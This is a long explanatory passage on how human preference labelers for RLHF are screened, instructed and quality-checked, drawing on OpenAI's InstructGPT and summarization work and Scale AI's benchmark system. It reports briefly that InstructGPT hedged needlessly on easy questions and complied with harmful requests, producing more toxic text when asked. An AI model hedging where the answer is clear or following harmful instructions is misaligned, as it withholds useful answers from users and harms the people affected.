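The flagging cutoff is harder to interpret because a candidate who never flags anything still agrees with the researchers on every harmless item. If three-quarters of the test items were harmless, that candidate would score 75%. Ouyang and colleagues don't report the proportion. A buyer who copies the test can avoid this problem by scoring the sensitive and harmless items separately.

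The length of the test also affects how precise the scores are. On 100 items, a candidate whose true agreement rate is 75% will usually score between 67% and 83%, depending on which items come up. That range is too wide to justify rejecting someone at 74% and accepting someone at 76%, so there is good reason to keep the cutoffs soft.

Candidates scored higher on all three tests by agreeing with OpenAI's researchers, who supplied the answers or the grades. A candidate who recognized a regional insult that the researchers didn't know would lose a point for flagging it. Only the self-assessment gave credit for knowledge the researchers lacked, but it also rewarded confidence. The screening was therefore good for finding people who would apply OpenAI's standards, but less so for finding people who would notice what OpenAI had missed.

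The screening test also focused on sensitive material, which was a small part of the job. Three of the four criteria dealt with it, while labelers marked 6.9% of the reward model's training prompts as sensitive. That emphasis is defensible if mistakes on those prompts do the most damage, and labelers also need to recognize offensive answers to harmless prompts. But a developer mainly concerned with factual accuracy would need a different test, with planted errors for candidates to find.

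OpenAI also hired a separate group of unscreened labelers from the same vendors and used none of their work for training. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the screened team, and agreed with one another on 77% of choices, compared with 73% for the screened team. On ordinary prompts, there is no sign that screening changed which model labelers preferred overall or made them more consistent. The comparison is weaker evidence about sensitive prompts, which are too rare to affect the averages much. Differences in the items each group received could also explain the gap in agreement.

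### A small team or a broad one

Ouyang and colleagues kept their team small so that they could communicate closely with people who did the job full-time. Labelers could ask about unclear cases in a shared chat room. Stiennon and colleagues had gone further in 2020, with office hours and occasional one-on-one video calls about disagreements. Close contact is especially useful when the task is changing. The InstructGPT instructions changed as the researchers worked out what they wanted to measure, and changes are much easier to explain to 40 people than to a thousand.

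A small team also needs less training for the same amount of work. Labelers ranked outputs for about 51,000 InstructGPT prompts, including those set aside to test the reward model. With 40 people, that is nearly 1,300 prompts each. With 1,000 people, it would be 51 each, and each person would spend longer on a 100-item entry test than on the labeling itself.

A small group of labelers can, however, leave out people whose judgment differs. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their team didn't represent everyone who would use the models or be affected by them. To limit costs, they had most comparisons labeled by just one contractor each, so the data usually doesn't show where labelers would have disagreed. Stiennon and colleagues argue that labelers should include members of the groups a model will affect, particularly on tasks where people disagree about what the model should do.

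Hiring more people through the same vendors won't necessarily solve this, because breadth depends much more on where a developer recruits than on the size of the team. Suppose a developer wants to know how often the public would prefer a cautious answer to a blunt one, and individuals' rates vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With 40 people drawn at random from the public, the error from the choice of people would be about 1.6 points. Using 1,000 people would reduce it to 0.3 points, an improvement hardly worth the expense. But if the people who work for labeling vendors favor caution 10 points more often than the public does, that gap remains however many of them the developer hires.

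Nationality alone is also a poor guide to how broad a range of views labelers represent. InstructGPT's survey had respondents from ten countries, but seven of those had only one respondent each. One Zimbabwean labeler can't show what Zimbabweans generally prefer. Nearly all the prompts were in English, and the researchers generally told labelers to skip items that required expertise they lacked. Labelers sometimes used a translation service for simple requests in other languages, which gave them the meaning but not necessarily the tone.

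The right choice of labelers depends on what they are judging. A small trained team is better for deciding whether a summary contains something that isn't in the source, because there is a correct answer and training helps people find it. But if labelers have to decide whether a joke is offensive or advice is too blunt, training them to agree with the researchers removes differences the developer may want to know about. In that case, a sensible plan is to have a small team make most of the labels and recruit a second group elsewhere to judge a sample of the same items. The developer can then see where the groups differ before the reward model learns only one group's judgments, though these differences may not carry through to the finished model.

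New labelers are also useful for judging the finished model. When Nakano and colleagues compared WebGPT's answers with popular answers from Reddit, they hired new contractors who hadn't seen the detailed training instructions and gave them only a short guide, because they were concerned that the detailed criteria might not match what real users want. Labelers who have spent months applying a developer's rules are good at telling whether the model follows them, but less able than outsiders to tell whether the rules produce answers anyone wants.

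### The Sama workers had a different job

Many accounts of preference labeling cite the low wages of Kenyan workers who labeled text for OpenAI, first reported in TIME's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (January 2023). Sama, a San Francisco company with staff in Kenya, Uganda and India, employed the workers. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI underpaying Kenyan workers who are making platform less toxic* (2023), they earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour and went through tens of thousands of lines of text.

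Their labels were for a toxicity detector. According to an excerpt from the TIME article reposted by Nexa, OpenAI needed labeled examples of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse to train the detector to recognize them. Tech Newsday reported that OpenAI had confirmed that Kenyan workers helped develop a tool that tags problematic content.

Workers who label toxicity put each piece of text into a category, such as hate speech, and don't have to judge which of two answers is more helpful. Their labels train a classifier that can filter text rather than a reward model.

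The two jobs are easy to confuse because OpenAI outsourced both, and both involved offensive material. InstructGPT's labelers also marked outputs that contained sexual or violent content or denigrated a protected class. But those labelers came through Upwork and Scale AI, and the reward model learned from their rankings. Sama's wages therefore aren't evidence of what preference labelers earned, and the favorable answers from 19 InstructGPT labelers don't show how Sama treated its staff. The Sama case is still relevant to anyone buying labels, because it shows that one developer can have satisfied contractors on one project and very low-paid workers on another.

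### Who labels in 2025 and 2026

Today's models write legal arguments, mathematical proofs and large programs, and someone without training in the field often can't tell which of two answers is better. Developers therefore hire specialists with professional or academic credentials through firms such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI's Outlier. Lower-paid outsourced staff work alongside them, often on more general tasks.

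Specialists are harder to test than other labelers. OpenAI's earlier tests all used its researchers' answers as the standard, but a machine-learning researcher usually can't grade a cardiologist's judgment of a treatment plan. A degree or license shows that candidates have studied the subject, but not that they will read two long answers carefully or notice an error in a confidently worded one. The developer can test for this by giving candidates answers in which another specialist has planted errors, and can have specialists review a sample of each other's work.

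WebGPT offers another way to reduce the need for experts. Its answers came with quoted references, and labelers judged whether the sources supported each claim, without doing their own research. This works when a reliable source states the answer plainly, but it is much less useful for a new proof or an unusual diagnosis, where the labeler has to judge the reasoning itself.

As labeling has become more specialized, the public has learned less about who does it. The leading developers don't even disclose how much of their preference data comes from people, so outsiders can't tell whether "expert feedback" means a licensed doctor judging medical answers or a recent graduate judging answers on every subject.

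A company buying its own labels can write the contract so that the vendor must report, for each type of task, where it recruited the labelers, how it tested them, whether it paid them by the hour or by the item, and what share of the labels the busiest labelers produced. The same terms have to cover any subcontractors, or the report will describe only the people the vendor hired directly.

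## Writing the question and the instructions

After choosing the labelers, a developer has to decide what to ask them and what form their answers should take. OpenAI tried four answer formats between 2019 and 2022. Over the same years, its instructions grew from a few lines to long documents with definitions, examples and rules for settling conflicts.

### Ratings, choices and rankings

Ziegler and colleagues first asked labelers to rate outputs from 1 to 10. A rating can carry more information than a choice, because it also shows how good each output is. But careful labelers used the scale differently. One might give two summaries a 5 and an 8, while another gives them a 7 and a 9. They agree on which is better, but the second labeler's 7 for the worse summary is almost as high as the first's 8 for the better one. OpenAI had to convert everyone's scores to a common scale, and noise in the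 scores made that difficult.

The scores could also bunch at a few values, such as 7 and 8. A freelancer who entered 7 every time without reading would then rarely be off by more than a point, and could pass the vendor's checks. Scores also drifted during training, because labelers adjusted to what the policy was producing. A summary that scored 8 early in a run might score 6 later, after the labelers had seen better ones.

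Comparisons avoid most of this, because one person judges all the outputs at once and is equally strict with each. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) collected aesthetic judgments in both formats and found the same differences in how people use a scale. One annotator's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of scores at the extremes (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. The annotators disagreed much less about the order. When the researchers turned the scores into rankings, annotators' correlations with the group consensus ranged from 0.71 to 0.87, not far below the 0.78 to 0.92 for pairwise choices.

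OpenAI's later formats all asked for an order:

| Format | Labeler's answer | Pairs put in order |
|---|---|---|
| Best of four (2019) | The best output | 3 of 6 |
| Confidence scale (2020) | One of nine points between "A is better" and "B is better" | 1 of 1 |
| Ranking (2022) | An order for four to nine outputs | 6 to 36 |

A labeler who has read all four outputs has probably noticed which is worst, but best of four throws that away.

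The 2020 scale recorded how confident the labeler was. Stiennon and colleagues trained the reward model only on which summary the labeler preferred, and used the confidence values to decide which answers to compare candidate reward models on. For each labeler, they found the confidence level above which that person's answers should match the researchers' 80% of the time, and used only the answers above it. Low-confidence answers improved the reward model less than high-confidence ones, but leaving them out of training made it worse.

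*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) discarded such answers. Ten people repeated their judgments after three days. They picked the same side in 34 of 46 comparisons (73.9%) where they had first called a response "much better", and in 17 of 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better". The researchers then tested models only on the "much better" choices. With so few comparisons, the gap could easily be chance. Dropping doubtful answers also makes more sense for a test set than for training data, where Stiennon and colleagues found that they still helped.

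These scales measure slightly different things. A labeler can be certain that one answer is slightly better, so the instructions should make clear whether the developer wants to know how sure the labeler is or how much better the answer is. Lambert describes five-point and eight-point scales as common ways to record the strength of a preference. A scale with an even number of points does not allow a tie. Even with these scales, developers often reduce the rating to a winner and a loser before training.

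Ranking gave InstructGPT many comparisons from each reading of a prompt, but the 36 pairs in a ranking of nine outputs are not 36 separate judgments. A labeler who puts A above B and B above C has also put A above C, perhaps without comparing the two. Each output also appears in eight pairs, so when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs into one pool, a single pass could adjust the reward model on the same text eight times, which explains why it overfitted.

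Training on all the pairs from a prompt together also took less computation. The reward model scores each of the nine outputs once and uses those scores for all 36 pairs, whereas training on each pair separately would take 72 scorings. Averaging the loss over the pairs keeps a ranking of nine outputs from counting six times as much as a ranking of four.

OpenAI kept ratings for evaluation, where a developer needs to know whether even the best output is good. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers score summaries from 1 to 7 and described what a 1, a 4 and a 7 meant. For accuracy, a summary with even a trivial statement that wasn't in the post could score no more than a 5. These descriptions leave less room for labelers to apply their own standards. They also let the researchers report that 45% of their best model's summaries earned a perfect overall score, compared with 23% of the human-written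 ones. A win rate alone couldn't have shown that more than half of the model's summaries fell short of a perfect score.

### What OpenAI told the labelers

The 2019 instructions for summarizing Reddit posts were just under 60 words long. A good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own. A bad one included information that wasn't in the text. The criteria for a good summary also included being "a good summary in general", which is circular. The instructions for news articles added a rule against quotations that didn't appear word for word in the article. For happy continuations, labelers had to consider the mood of the characters, the narrator and the events, and to reject anything sexually explicit or offensive, even if it was cheerful.

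Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that the written instructions didn't fully define the task, so labelers working on the style tasks also learned from about 50 comparisons that the researchers had labeled. Examples work well for judgments that are hard to put into a rule, such as whether a bittersweet ending counts as happy. But a labeler who sees only the researcher's choice has to guess the reason for it. Examples also give little coverage of rare problems, since a mistake that appears in 1 item out of 20 will appear only about five times in 100 examples.

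It isn't clear what the 2019 labelers were told. In discussing copying, the paper says the researchers told them to penalize redundancy, but the instructions in its appendix don't mention redundancy. The labelers may have learned to do so from the examples or from Scale AI's training. A buyer should keep the exact text that labelers saw, along with every example and later correction, because these records may be the only way to explain a model's behavior afterward.

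The 2020 instructions were much longer. They explained Reddit and its slang, worked through a sample comparison and answered questions from the first few labelers. They also listed six qualities, roughly in order of importance: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, serving the post's purpose, brevity and matching its style. Stiennon and colleagues told labelers there were no firm rules for trading these off, and that they would learn through practice and feedback.

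Labelers had to write down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the post. A sample post in the paper shows why this might help. In it, a 20-year-old man is about to go on his first date ever, with someone he met at a festival. He had a girlfriend for three years but never took her on a date. The human-written summary begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship". Someone could easily think he is finally taking out his girlfriend of three years, but a labeler who had already read the post would fill in the right meaning without noticing the problem.

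Stiennon and colleagues found this step helpful for exposing ambiguity, though they don't report a test without it. It suits summaries because people often read them in place of the original. It would be less useful for answers, which users read with their question in mind.

Early in the InstructGPT project, labelers had to mark whether an output was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped that question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text, and replaced it with narrower ones, such as whether the output contained violent content or denigrated a protected class. A labeler can answer these from the text alone, but they don't cover unexpected kinds of harm.

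Before work begins, buyers and vendors now agree on detailed documents that set priorities and give rules for unusual cases. Lambert cites OpenAI's InstructGPT instructions as a well-known example.

### How instructions turned into habits

The 2019 summarizer learned to copy sentences from its source, which its designers hadn't intended, partly because labelers were instructed to penalize inaccuracy but not copying. Sentences copied from an article usually stay true, so when GPT-2 occasionally copied, its summaries were accurate and labelers preferred them. Training then made copying more common. The rule about quotations probably made copying even safer for news articles. When the researchers checked 30 news summaries from each model, 29 from the tuned model were accurate, compared with 6 from the original.

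This can't be the whole explanation, because labelers also preferred the copied text to summaries written by people. Some of them may have used copying as a quick check for accuracy. A line in the instructions about paraphrasing would still have given Scale AI a reason to correct them.

InstructGPT, by contrast, tended to hedge. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could predict the result accurately. It then listed factors such as the cannonball's density and the distance to the pumpkin, and mentioned only at the end that the pumpkin might be obliterated. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the hedging comes partly from their instruction to reward "epistemic humility", meaning openness about what isn't known.

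The suspicion is plausible. A labeler who isn't sure which of two answers is right can safely choose the cautious one. The reward model then learns to score phrases like "there is no way to predict" highly, and the policy uses them for easy questions too. But the researchers picked this prompt to illustrate the problem. They didn't count how often the problem occurred or train a comparison model without the instruction.

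Ouyang and colleagues could have limited the rule to questions where the evidence is unclear, and included examples in which a direct answer beats a hedged one. Their instructions for the final evaluation do something like this. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should correct the false premise instead of saying the matter is unclear. They also thought they could greatly reduce the hedging by having people search for prompts that trigger it and adding those prompts to the training data.

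### One risky request, ranked twice

InstructGPT's labelers were instructed to put helpfulness to the user first when ranking outputs for training, but usually to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

Suppose a tenant asks how to keep a gas heater running when its safety valve keeps shutting it off. Answer A gives correct instructions for bypassing the valve. Answer B explains that this could fill the room with gas and advises the tenant to turn off the supply and call a technician.

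Under the training order, A ranks first because it does what the user asked. The reward model learns to score A above B, and the policy becomes more likely to write answers like A.

Under the evaluation order, B ranks first. The evaluation instructions did allow an answer that was slightly less truthful or harmless to rank higher if it was much more helpful and did not concern a high-stakes matter such as medical or legal advice. Answer A does not qualify because it is far more dangerous than B.

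The two orders often lead to the same choice. If the tenant asks how to remove a stripped screw, one answer might explain the method but omit safety glasses, while another just recommends hiring someone. The explanation is much more helpful and only slightly less safe, so it ranks higher under either order.

Ouyang and colleagues put truthfulness and harmlessness first when evaluating the model because those were what they really cared about. They didn't do the same in training because they would have had to decide when the model should refuse. That depends on the application, since even toxic text has a legitimate use in training a filter. A model that learns to refuse may also turn down innocent requests. As a result, InstructGPT in most cases follows instructions even when this could cause harm, which they describe as perhaps their models' greatest limitation. When told to be as biased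 as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

Evaluating by a stricter standard at least avoids overstating the model's performance. But it makes a bad score hard to interpret, because training may have failed, or it may have successfully taught the other order of priorities. A developer who uses two sets of instructions can tell which happened by having labelers judge a sample of the same outputs under both sets.

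### Asking what is wrong

Even with one set of priorities, two honest labelers can disagree about whether an inaccurate summary is better than one that leaves out the main point. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking labelers to describe a summary's problems or correct it, instead of making an overall choice. Two labelers might disagree about which problem is most important but still agree that both are real, which would make careless labelers easier to spot.

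CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, tested a similar method. Annotators read two long answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, highlighted passages they liked or disliked, and ticked boxes to explain why. They also chose the better answer. The Llama model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and the researchers trained it to prefer each new version to the one before.

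The full task took 455 seconds per pair of answers, compared with 419 for the choice alone, because annotators spent most of the time reading. In human evaluations, the model trained on the rewrites had an Elo rating of 1634, against 1465 for the model trained on ordinary choices. That gap corresponds to winning about 73% of the time, with a confidence interval of 51% to 81%. Part of the gain may come from the rewriting, which produced better answers than the annotators had originally seen.

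The experiment doesn't settle whether people agree more about problems than about overall quality. Annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better, but hardly at all on which exact passages to mark. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that the annotators would often have accepted one another's marks, which is the kind of agreement Ziegler and colleagues had in mind, but nobody asked the annotators whether they would. Until someone does, a buyer can't use overlap between marked passages to identify bad labelers.

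Written feedback can also improve the reward model. Some newer reward models write a critique of two answers before picking one. With only two options, such a model can pick the right answer for a bad reason and still receive full reward. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewarded critiques that resembled human ones, and their models beat those trained only on whether the final pick was correct. Human critiques are expensive, so they also trained a second model to extend this kind of reward to data without human critiques.

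### Rubrics

A rubric replaces the overall choice with a list of criteria that a judge marks as met or not met. Each criterion has a weight, and an answer's score is the weight of the criteria it meets divided by the weight of all the criteria. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a developer can work out a preference between two answers from their rubric scores, but can't tell from a preference which criteria each answer met.

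Someone still has to decide how much each criterion matters. Suppose accuracy is worth 3 points, completeness 2 and politeness 1. An accurate answer that is incomplete and rude scores 3 out of 6, and so does a complete, polite answer that is wrong. Whoever set the weights has weighed accuracy against completeness for every item, so the labeler no longer has to. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) try to avoid fixed points by treating the pattern of met and unmet criteria as evidence about an answer's overall quality, as some exams do with right and wrong answers.

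Rubrics work better when they are specific. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) tested this with AI models as judges. Training with a separate rubric for each prompt improved results on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, by up to 31% over training with direct ratings. A single general rubric for every prompt did worse because it missed what each question required. OpenAI's 2019 criteria for summaries were similarly general.

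Rubrics have worked less well with human experts. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practicing attorneys judge AI-written work on 30 legal tasks, some of it with rubrics and some by choosing between two versions. The researchers had prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to produce each piece at three levels of quality. Rankings based on the attorneys' choices had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, compared with 0.15 for rankings based on their rubric scores. Choosing between versions also took less than half as long as scoring with rubrics.

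A single choice was much less reliable than the 0.91 suggests. It matched the intended order about 67% of the time, compared with 54% for rubric scores, and the study collected about 51 choices per task. The intended order is also questionable because it came from the prompts. If those prompts changed something the rubrics didn't list, such as emphasis or structure, the rubrics would have missed it even if attorneys applied them perfectly.

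A comparison is still the better main question when the quality of the work is hard to spell out. Rubrics are more useful when a developer can list the requirements in advance or needs to know which one an answer failed. A buyer who wants some of the benefits of each can ask labelers to choose first and then mark the passages that decided their choice. In CH-Wang and colleagues' experiment, this would have added about half a minute to a seven-minute task.

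## Checking labelers when answers are due in minutes

Vendors usually check whether labelers follow instructions by having people review one another's work. In 2019 the 30-minute turnaround left no time for that, so Scale AI tested the labelers instead. The company published its account of the system on November 12, 2019, about eight weeks after OpenAI announced the project's results.

### The usual safeguards

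On most projects, Scale AI gave each item to several people, who worked on it either one after another or at the same time. This caught mistakes and let the company grade each person against the finished answer. Scale AI also usually held back each batch for a while, so it could redo items it came to doubt as it learned more about how reliable each labeler was.

Neither safeguard fits into 30 minutes. If people work one after another, the item waits in a queue for each of them. If they work at the same time, the vendor needs many more people. With three labelers per item, 30 seconds per judgment and 5,000 finished items an hour, the vendor needs about 125 people working at any moment, compared with 42 if one person labels each item.

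Holding a batch back for half an hour would reveal very little. At 30 seconds per judgment, a labeler finishes 60 items in that time. If one item in ten is a test with a known answer, the vendor has six results to judge the labeler by, and fewer if the items also spend time in a queue.

### Testing the labeler

Scale AI already checked labelers with benchmark tasks, but its in-house quality team made most of them by hand. OpenAI would have had to wait for that team before each new experiment. OpenAI's labeling tasks were also so subjective that the team would have struggled to find items with a clear answer. Scale AI therefore automated the process. For each new project, its system gave a small sample of items to several of the company's most trusted labelers and turned an item into a benchmark task if nearly all of them picked the same output. Freelancers could join only once there were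 enough benchmark tasks. The system mixed these into their work and stopped using people whose estimated reliability fell below a threshold.

This makes good use of the trusted labelers, because each item they settle can test any number of freelancers. But it takes time to set up. Suppose a vendor wants 200 benchmark tasks, and its five trusted labelers nearly all agree on one item in four. Each of them has to judge 800 items, which takes almost seven hours at 30 seconds per judgment, before the first freelancer can start.

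At first, the system served benchmark tasks at a fixed rate, so it took a long time to detect when a usually good labeler's work got worse. Scale AI changed the system to serve more benchmark tasks at the first sign of a drop in quality. According to Ziegler and colleagues, the rate also depended on the system's confidence that a labeler could handle a given category of item.

Neither company gives the actual rates, but an example shows why this helps. If one item in ten is a benchmark task, a labeler returns 90 real answers while completing ten benchmark tasks. If the system switches to one in two when there are signs of a problem, the next ten benchmark tasks take 20 items, and OpenAI receives ten doubtful answers instead of 90.

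### Alerts, audits and a daily repeat

Besides the benchmark tasks, Scale AI set up alerts for when the agreement rate between labelers, the number of labels per hour or the average time per item moved outside its normal range. These measures don't require known correct answers, so they cover the real items as well as the tests. An alert doesn't show the cause of a change, though. Labelers may speed up because they've gotten better at the task or because they've stopped reading.

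The quality team also audited labelers whose scores were close to the cutoff. The system is most likely to remove a good labeler or keep a bad one in that range, so a few hours of human review catch more mistakes there than in a random sample.

Once a day, the system had workers relabel a small set of items that OpenAI's researchers had labeled themselves, and it alerted staff if the quality was too low. This was the only routine check against OpenAI's own judgment. The benchmark answers came from Scale AI's trusted labelers, so if those labelers misunderstood what OpenAI wanted, freelancers who misunderstood it the same way would score well on the benchmarks.

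The daily check had limits. In a sample of about 100 comparisons, the number OpenAI supplied, the agreement rate can easily move five percentage points by chance. If the daily sample reused examples that labelers had learned from, some may have remembered the answers. A buyer should keep a separate set of its own labels for these checks and never show the answers to anyone who might be tested on them.

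Before changing the system, Scale AI tested its ideas on "synthetic projects", which were copies of finished projects with a similar group of workers. It could adjust a setting and see how the workers reacted without risking a customer's data.

### Why the benchmarks were easy

Trusted labelers are more likely to agree on obvious items than on close ones, so easy items are overrepresented among the benchmarks. Scale AI acknowledged and accepted this because it wanted to remove people who were cheating or couldn't do the task, while leaving honest labelers free to disagree about close calls.

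A hypothetical pass mark shows what easy items gain. Suppose a labeler has to get at least 6 out of 10 benchmark tasks right, and has the same chance *p* of getting each one right. The chance of passing is:

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=6}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{10-k}$$

| Labeler | Chance of getting each task right | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses among four options | 25% | 2% |
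| Works honestly, tested on ordinary items | 60% | 63% |
| Works honestly, tested on easy items | 80% | 97% |
| Uses a shortcut | 75% | 92% |

OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another roughly 60% of the time. If the benchmarks were as hard as ordinary items, a labeler as good as the researchers would fail more than a third of the time. With easy benchmarks, almost all guessers fail but very few honest labelers do.

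But easy tests are a poor measure of how someone handles difficult items. A labeler could choose carefully when one output is clearly best, guess whenever two are close, and still pass the tests as often as someone who thinks hard about every item. Close comparisons matter a lot here because OpenAI mostly asked labelers to compare outputs from the same model, which were often similar.

Repeated testing can also remove honest labelers. One who passes each round 97% of the time has about a 50% chance of failing at least one round in 20, so a vendor that removed people after one failure would lose about half its good labelers. It's better to judge labelers by a running estimate based on their whole record. Ziegler and colleagues describe a model of this kind, and Scale AI later improved its version with Bayesian statistics, a standard way to update an estimate as evidence arrives.

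### When the longest option was usually right

The last row of the table describes a problem Scale AI ran into on one of OpenAI's style tasks, in which labelers picked the most vividly descriptive of four continuations. Scale AI's quality audit found that the work had gotten worse, and the average time per item had also started to fall.

The best answer was very often the longest one, so labelers could pass the checks by picking the longest option every time. They could do this at a glance and evidently earn far more than by working honestly, though neither company explains how it paid the freelancers. With pay per item, someone who needs 5 seconds instead of 30 earns six times as much an hour.

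Ziegler and colleagues cut the continuations off at a period between the 16th and 24th token, so their lengths differed by at most eight tokens. Length was still a useful cue, because the instructions told labelers to consider the quantity of physical detail as well as its vividness, and a few extra words leave room for another detail.

The benchmarks didn't catch labelers who just picked the longest option, because the trusted labelers, judging honestly, had usually agreed on that option too. If the longest option is the correct answer on three-quarters of the benchmarks, labelers who always pick it get 75% of them right and pass 92% of the time.

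Raising the pass mark doesn't solve this. At 8 out of 10, labelers who use the shortcut still pass 53% of the time, while honest labelers pass only 68% of the time. Adding more benchmarks of the same kind doesn't help much either. With 100 of them and a pass mark of 60, almost everyone who uses the shortcut would pass.

Scale AI instead added benchmarks in which the longest option was wrong and gave them extra weight. If five of the ten benchmarks are of this kind, someone who always picks the longest option scores 5 and always fails a pass mark of 6. Honest labelers still pass 97% of the time, as long as the new benchmarks are no harder than the old ones.

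This works only after someone has identified the shortcut. Falling times revealed this one, but a shortcut that takes almost as long as reading might not trigger an alert. Before the work starts, a buyer can check for likely cues by counting how often the right benchmark answer is the longest option, the first one listed or the one with the most words from the prompt. If a labeler could pass by following any one of these cues, the benchmarks need changing.

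Shortcuts such as picking the longest option are worse for the reward model than guessing. Random choices favor long and short outputs equally, so they mostly make the data noisier. Picking the longest option biases the data toward length, and the reward model learns to give longer text higher scores.

Scale AI doesn't report how many labels the shortcut affected or what happened to labels it had already returned. Ziegler and colleagues don't mention the episode. In their final evaluation, labelers from the same workforce preferred the tuned model's descriptive continuations to the original's 86% of the time. If some of them still favored length, that could have raised the score.

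### Where the two accounts differ

Scale AI was describing its own product, in a post that ends by inviting readers to apply for jobs or hire it for labeling. The labeling appendix in OpenAI's paper confirms the basic design but is less positive about how well it worked.

| | Scale AI | Ziegler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Could labelers recognize benchmark tasks? | No | Not at first, but the tasks became distinguishable during training |
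| Did poor labelers' answers reach OpenAI? | The system never returned answers from people below the threshold | Some may have trained the reward model before the labeler was caught |
| When did problems come to light? | Monitoring caught some of them quickly | Often after a training run had ended |
| How often did Scale AI check against OpenAI's own labels? | Daily | Sometimes |

The benchmarks became recognizable because they came from the original GPT-2, while the other items came more and more from the tuned policy. According to OpenAI's announcement, the original model copied about 8% of the sentences in its news summaries straight from the article, while the tuned model copied about 98%. Late in training, an item with four freshly worded summaries was therefore much more likely to be a benchmark. A labeler who noticed could read those items carefully and rush through the rest.

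There's no evidence that anyone did this. But even if nobody noticed, the benchmarks tested labelers on a kind of text they saw less and less often. Someone could be good at spotting an invented fact in GPT-2's summaries but bad at choosing among four copied ones. The vendor can keep the tests relevant by making new benchmarks from the policy's latest outputs, but then the trusted labelers have to keep working throughout the run.

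Both claims about poor labelers can be true, because Scale AI's promise depends on its estimate of a labeler's reliability when it returns an answer. If a reliable labeler starts guessing, the estimate stays above the threshold until enough benchmarks show the change, and OpenAI receives the answers given in the meantime.

OpenAI retrained its reward model from scratch on all the labels, so it could in principle have deleted a bad labeler's answers before the next retraining, but only if it knew who had given each answer. Scale AI's system returned only the chosen option, and Ziegler and colleagues note that customers didn't see the details of its quality control. A buyer can ask for an anonymous labeler number with every answer and a notice whenever the vendor removes someone. Deleting the answers still wouldn't undo earlier policy training.

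Scale AI's post gives no pass mark, no number of benchmarks, and no figures for how many people it removed or how much the labels improved. It explains how the system worked, but is weak evidence that it worked well. Ziegler and colleagues did measure the result, and found that labelers and researchers picked the same output less than half the time. They also had an interest in this finding, since poor labeling was a convenient explanation for why their summarizer copied. Still, their figures are the best available evidence, and they are consistent with the system removing most guessers but leaving many labelers who judged differently from OpenAI.

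### What slower batches allowed in 2020

OpenAI moved to large batches for its next summarization project, so checks no longer had to finish within minutes. Its researchers also took over much of the quality control, including paid training for labelers and dismissals.

During the project, Stiennon and colleagues drew about 10 to 20% of each labeler's items from a pool that other labelers also judged. These shared items could be as difficult as the rest of the work because, unlike benchmark tasks, they didn't need a right answer in advance. The researchers used agreement on them as a crude measure of quality. They also showed labelers where they had disagreed with others, so the checks both identified weak labelers and helped people improve.

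Besides the office hours and video calls with researchers, labelers had a chat room where they could discuss difficult comparisons with one another. OpenAI also built its own labeling website, where labelers could explain a choice or raise a concern about a question, whereas in the 2019 system they could answer only with a digit.

The explanations proved useful when labelers made a surprising choice, preferring the first three sentences of a news article to the summary a person had written for it. The 2019 labelers had done the same, and OpenAI's researchers had thought those labelers were wrong. This time the researchers looked at 143 of these judgments and studied the 20 in which the article's opening sentences had scored at least three points higher on a seven-point scale. In 13 of the 20, the human-written summary left out a key point, often because it was meant for someone who had already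 read the headline. In 10, it included information that wasn't in the article.

The labelers had good reasons in those cases. That doesn't prove the 2019 labelers did, because they were different people working under different conditions. But a developer who sees only the choices can't tell a careless shortcut from a sensible judgment, and may remove the labelers who noticed a real problem.

Stiennon and colleagues also checked whether the labelers' standards changed over time. Most batches included some comparisons between human-written summaries and those of a fixed model. Because the sources were constant, a change in how often labelers preferred one to the other would probably have meant that their standards had shifted. That rate stayed about the same.

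Even without a tight deadline, OpenAI usually paid for only one label per comparison. Taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77% but cost three times as much, and the team preferred more comparisons. A longer turnaround makes these checks possible, but they still take work. The whole process took thousands of hours of labelers' time and a lot of the researchers' own.

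### Newer ways to test labelers

Researchers have since looked for cheaper ways to make benchmark tasks, which they often call golden questions. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that the correct answers to these questions should be certain and that the questions should look like the other tasks. They had an existing reward model, rather than trusted labelers, predict which of two answers people would prefer, and selected the items where it was most confident. On most of six public datasets, the model's predictions for its most confident 10% of items matched the human labels more than 90% of the time.

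They then tested 90 people hired through Prolific, a website that recruits participants for studies. Some received golden questions selected this way. Others received a common survey attention check, an instruction such as "Please select the first option", which looks out of place enough that even someone skimming can notice it. In both groups, the researchers compared accuracy on the remaining items between people who got every check right and people who missed at least one. The difference was larger with the golden questions, so these were better at identifying careful workers.

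A vendor could use this method to make new benchmarks whenever the policy changes, without waiting for its best labelers. But if the reward model favors long answers, it will be most confident about items where one answer is much longer than the other, and labelers will again score well by picking the longest option. Liu and colleagues suggest having experts review the selected items, and those experts could also check for patterns like this.

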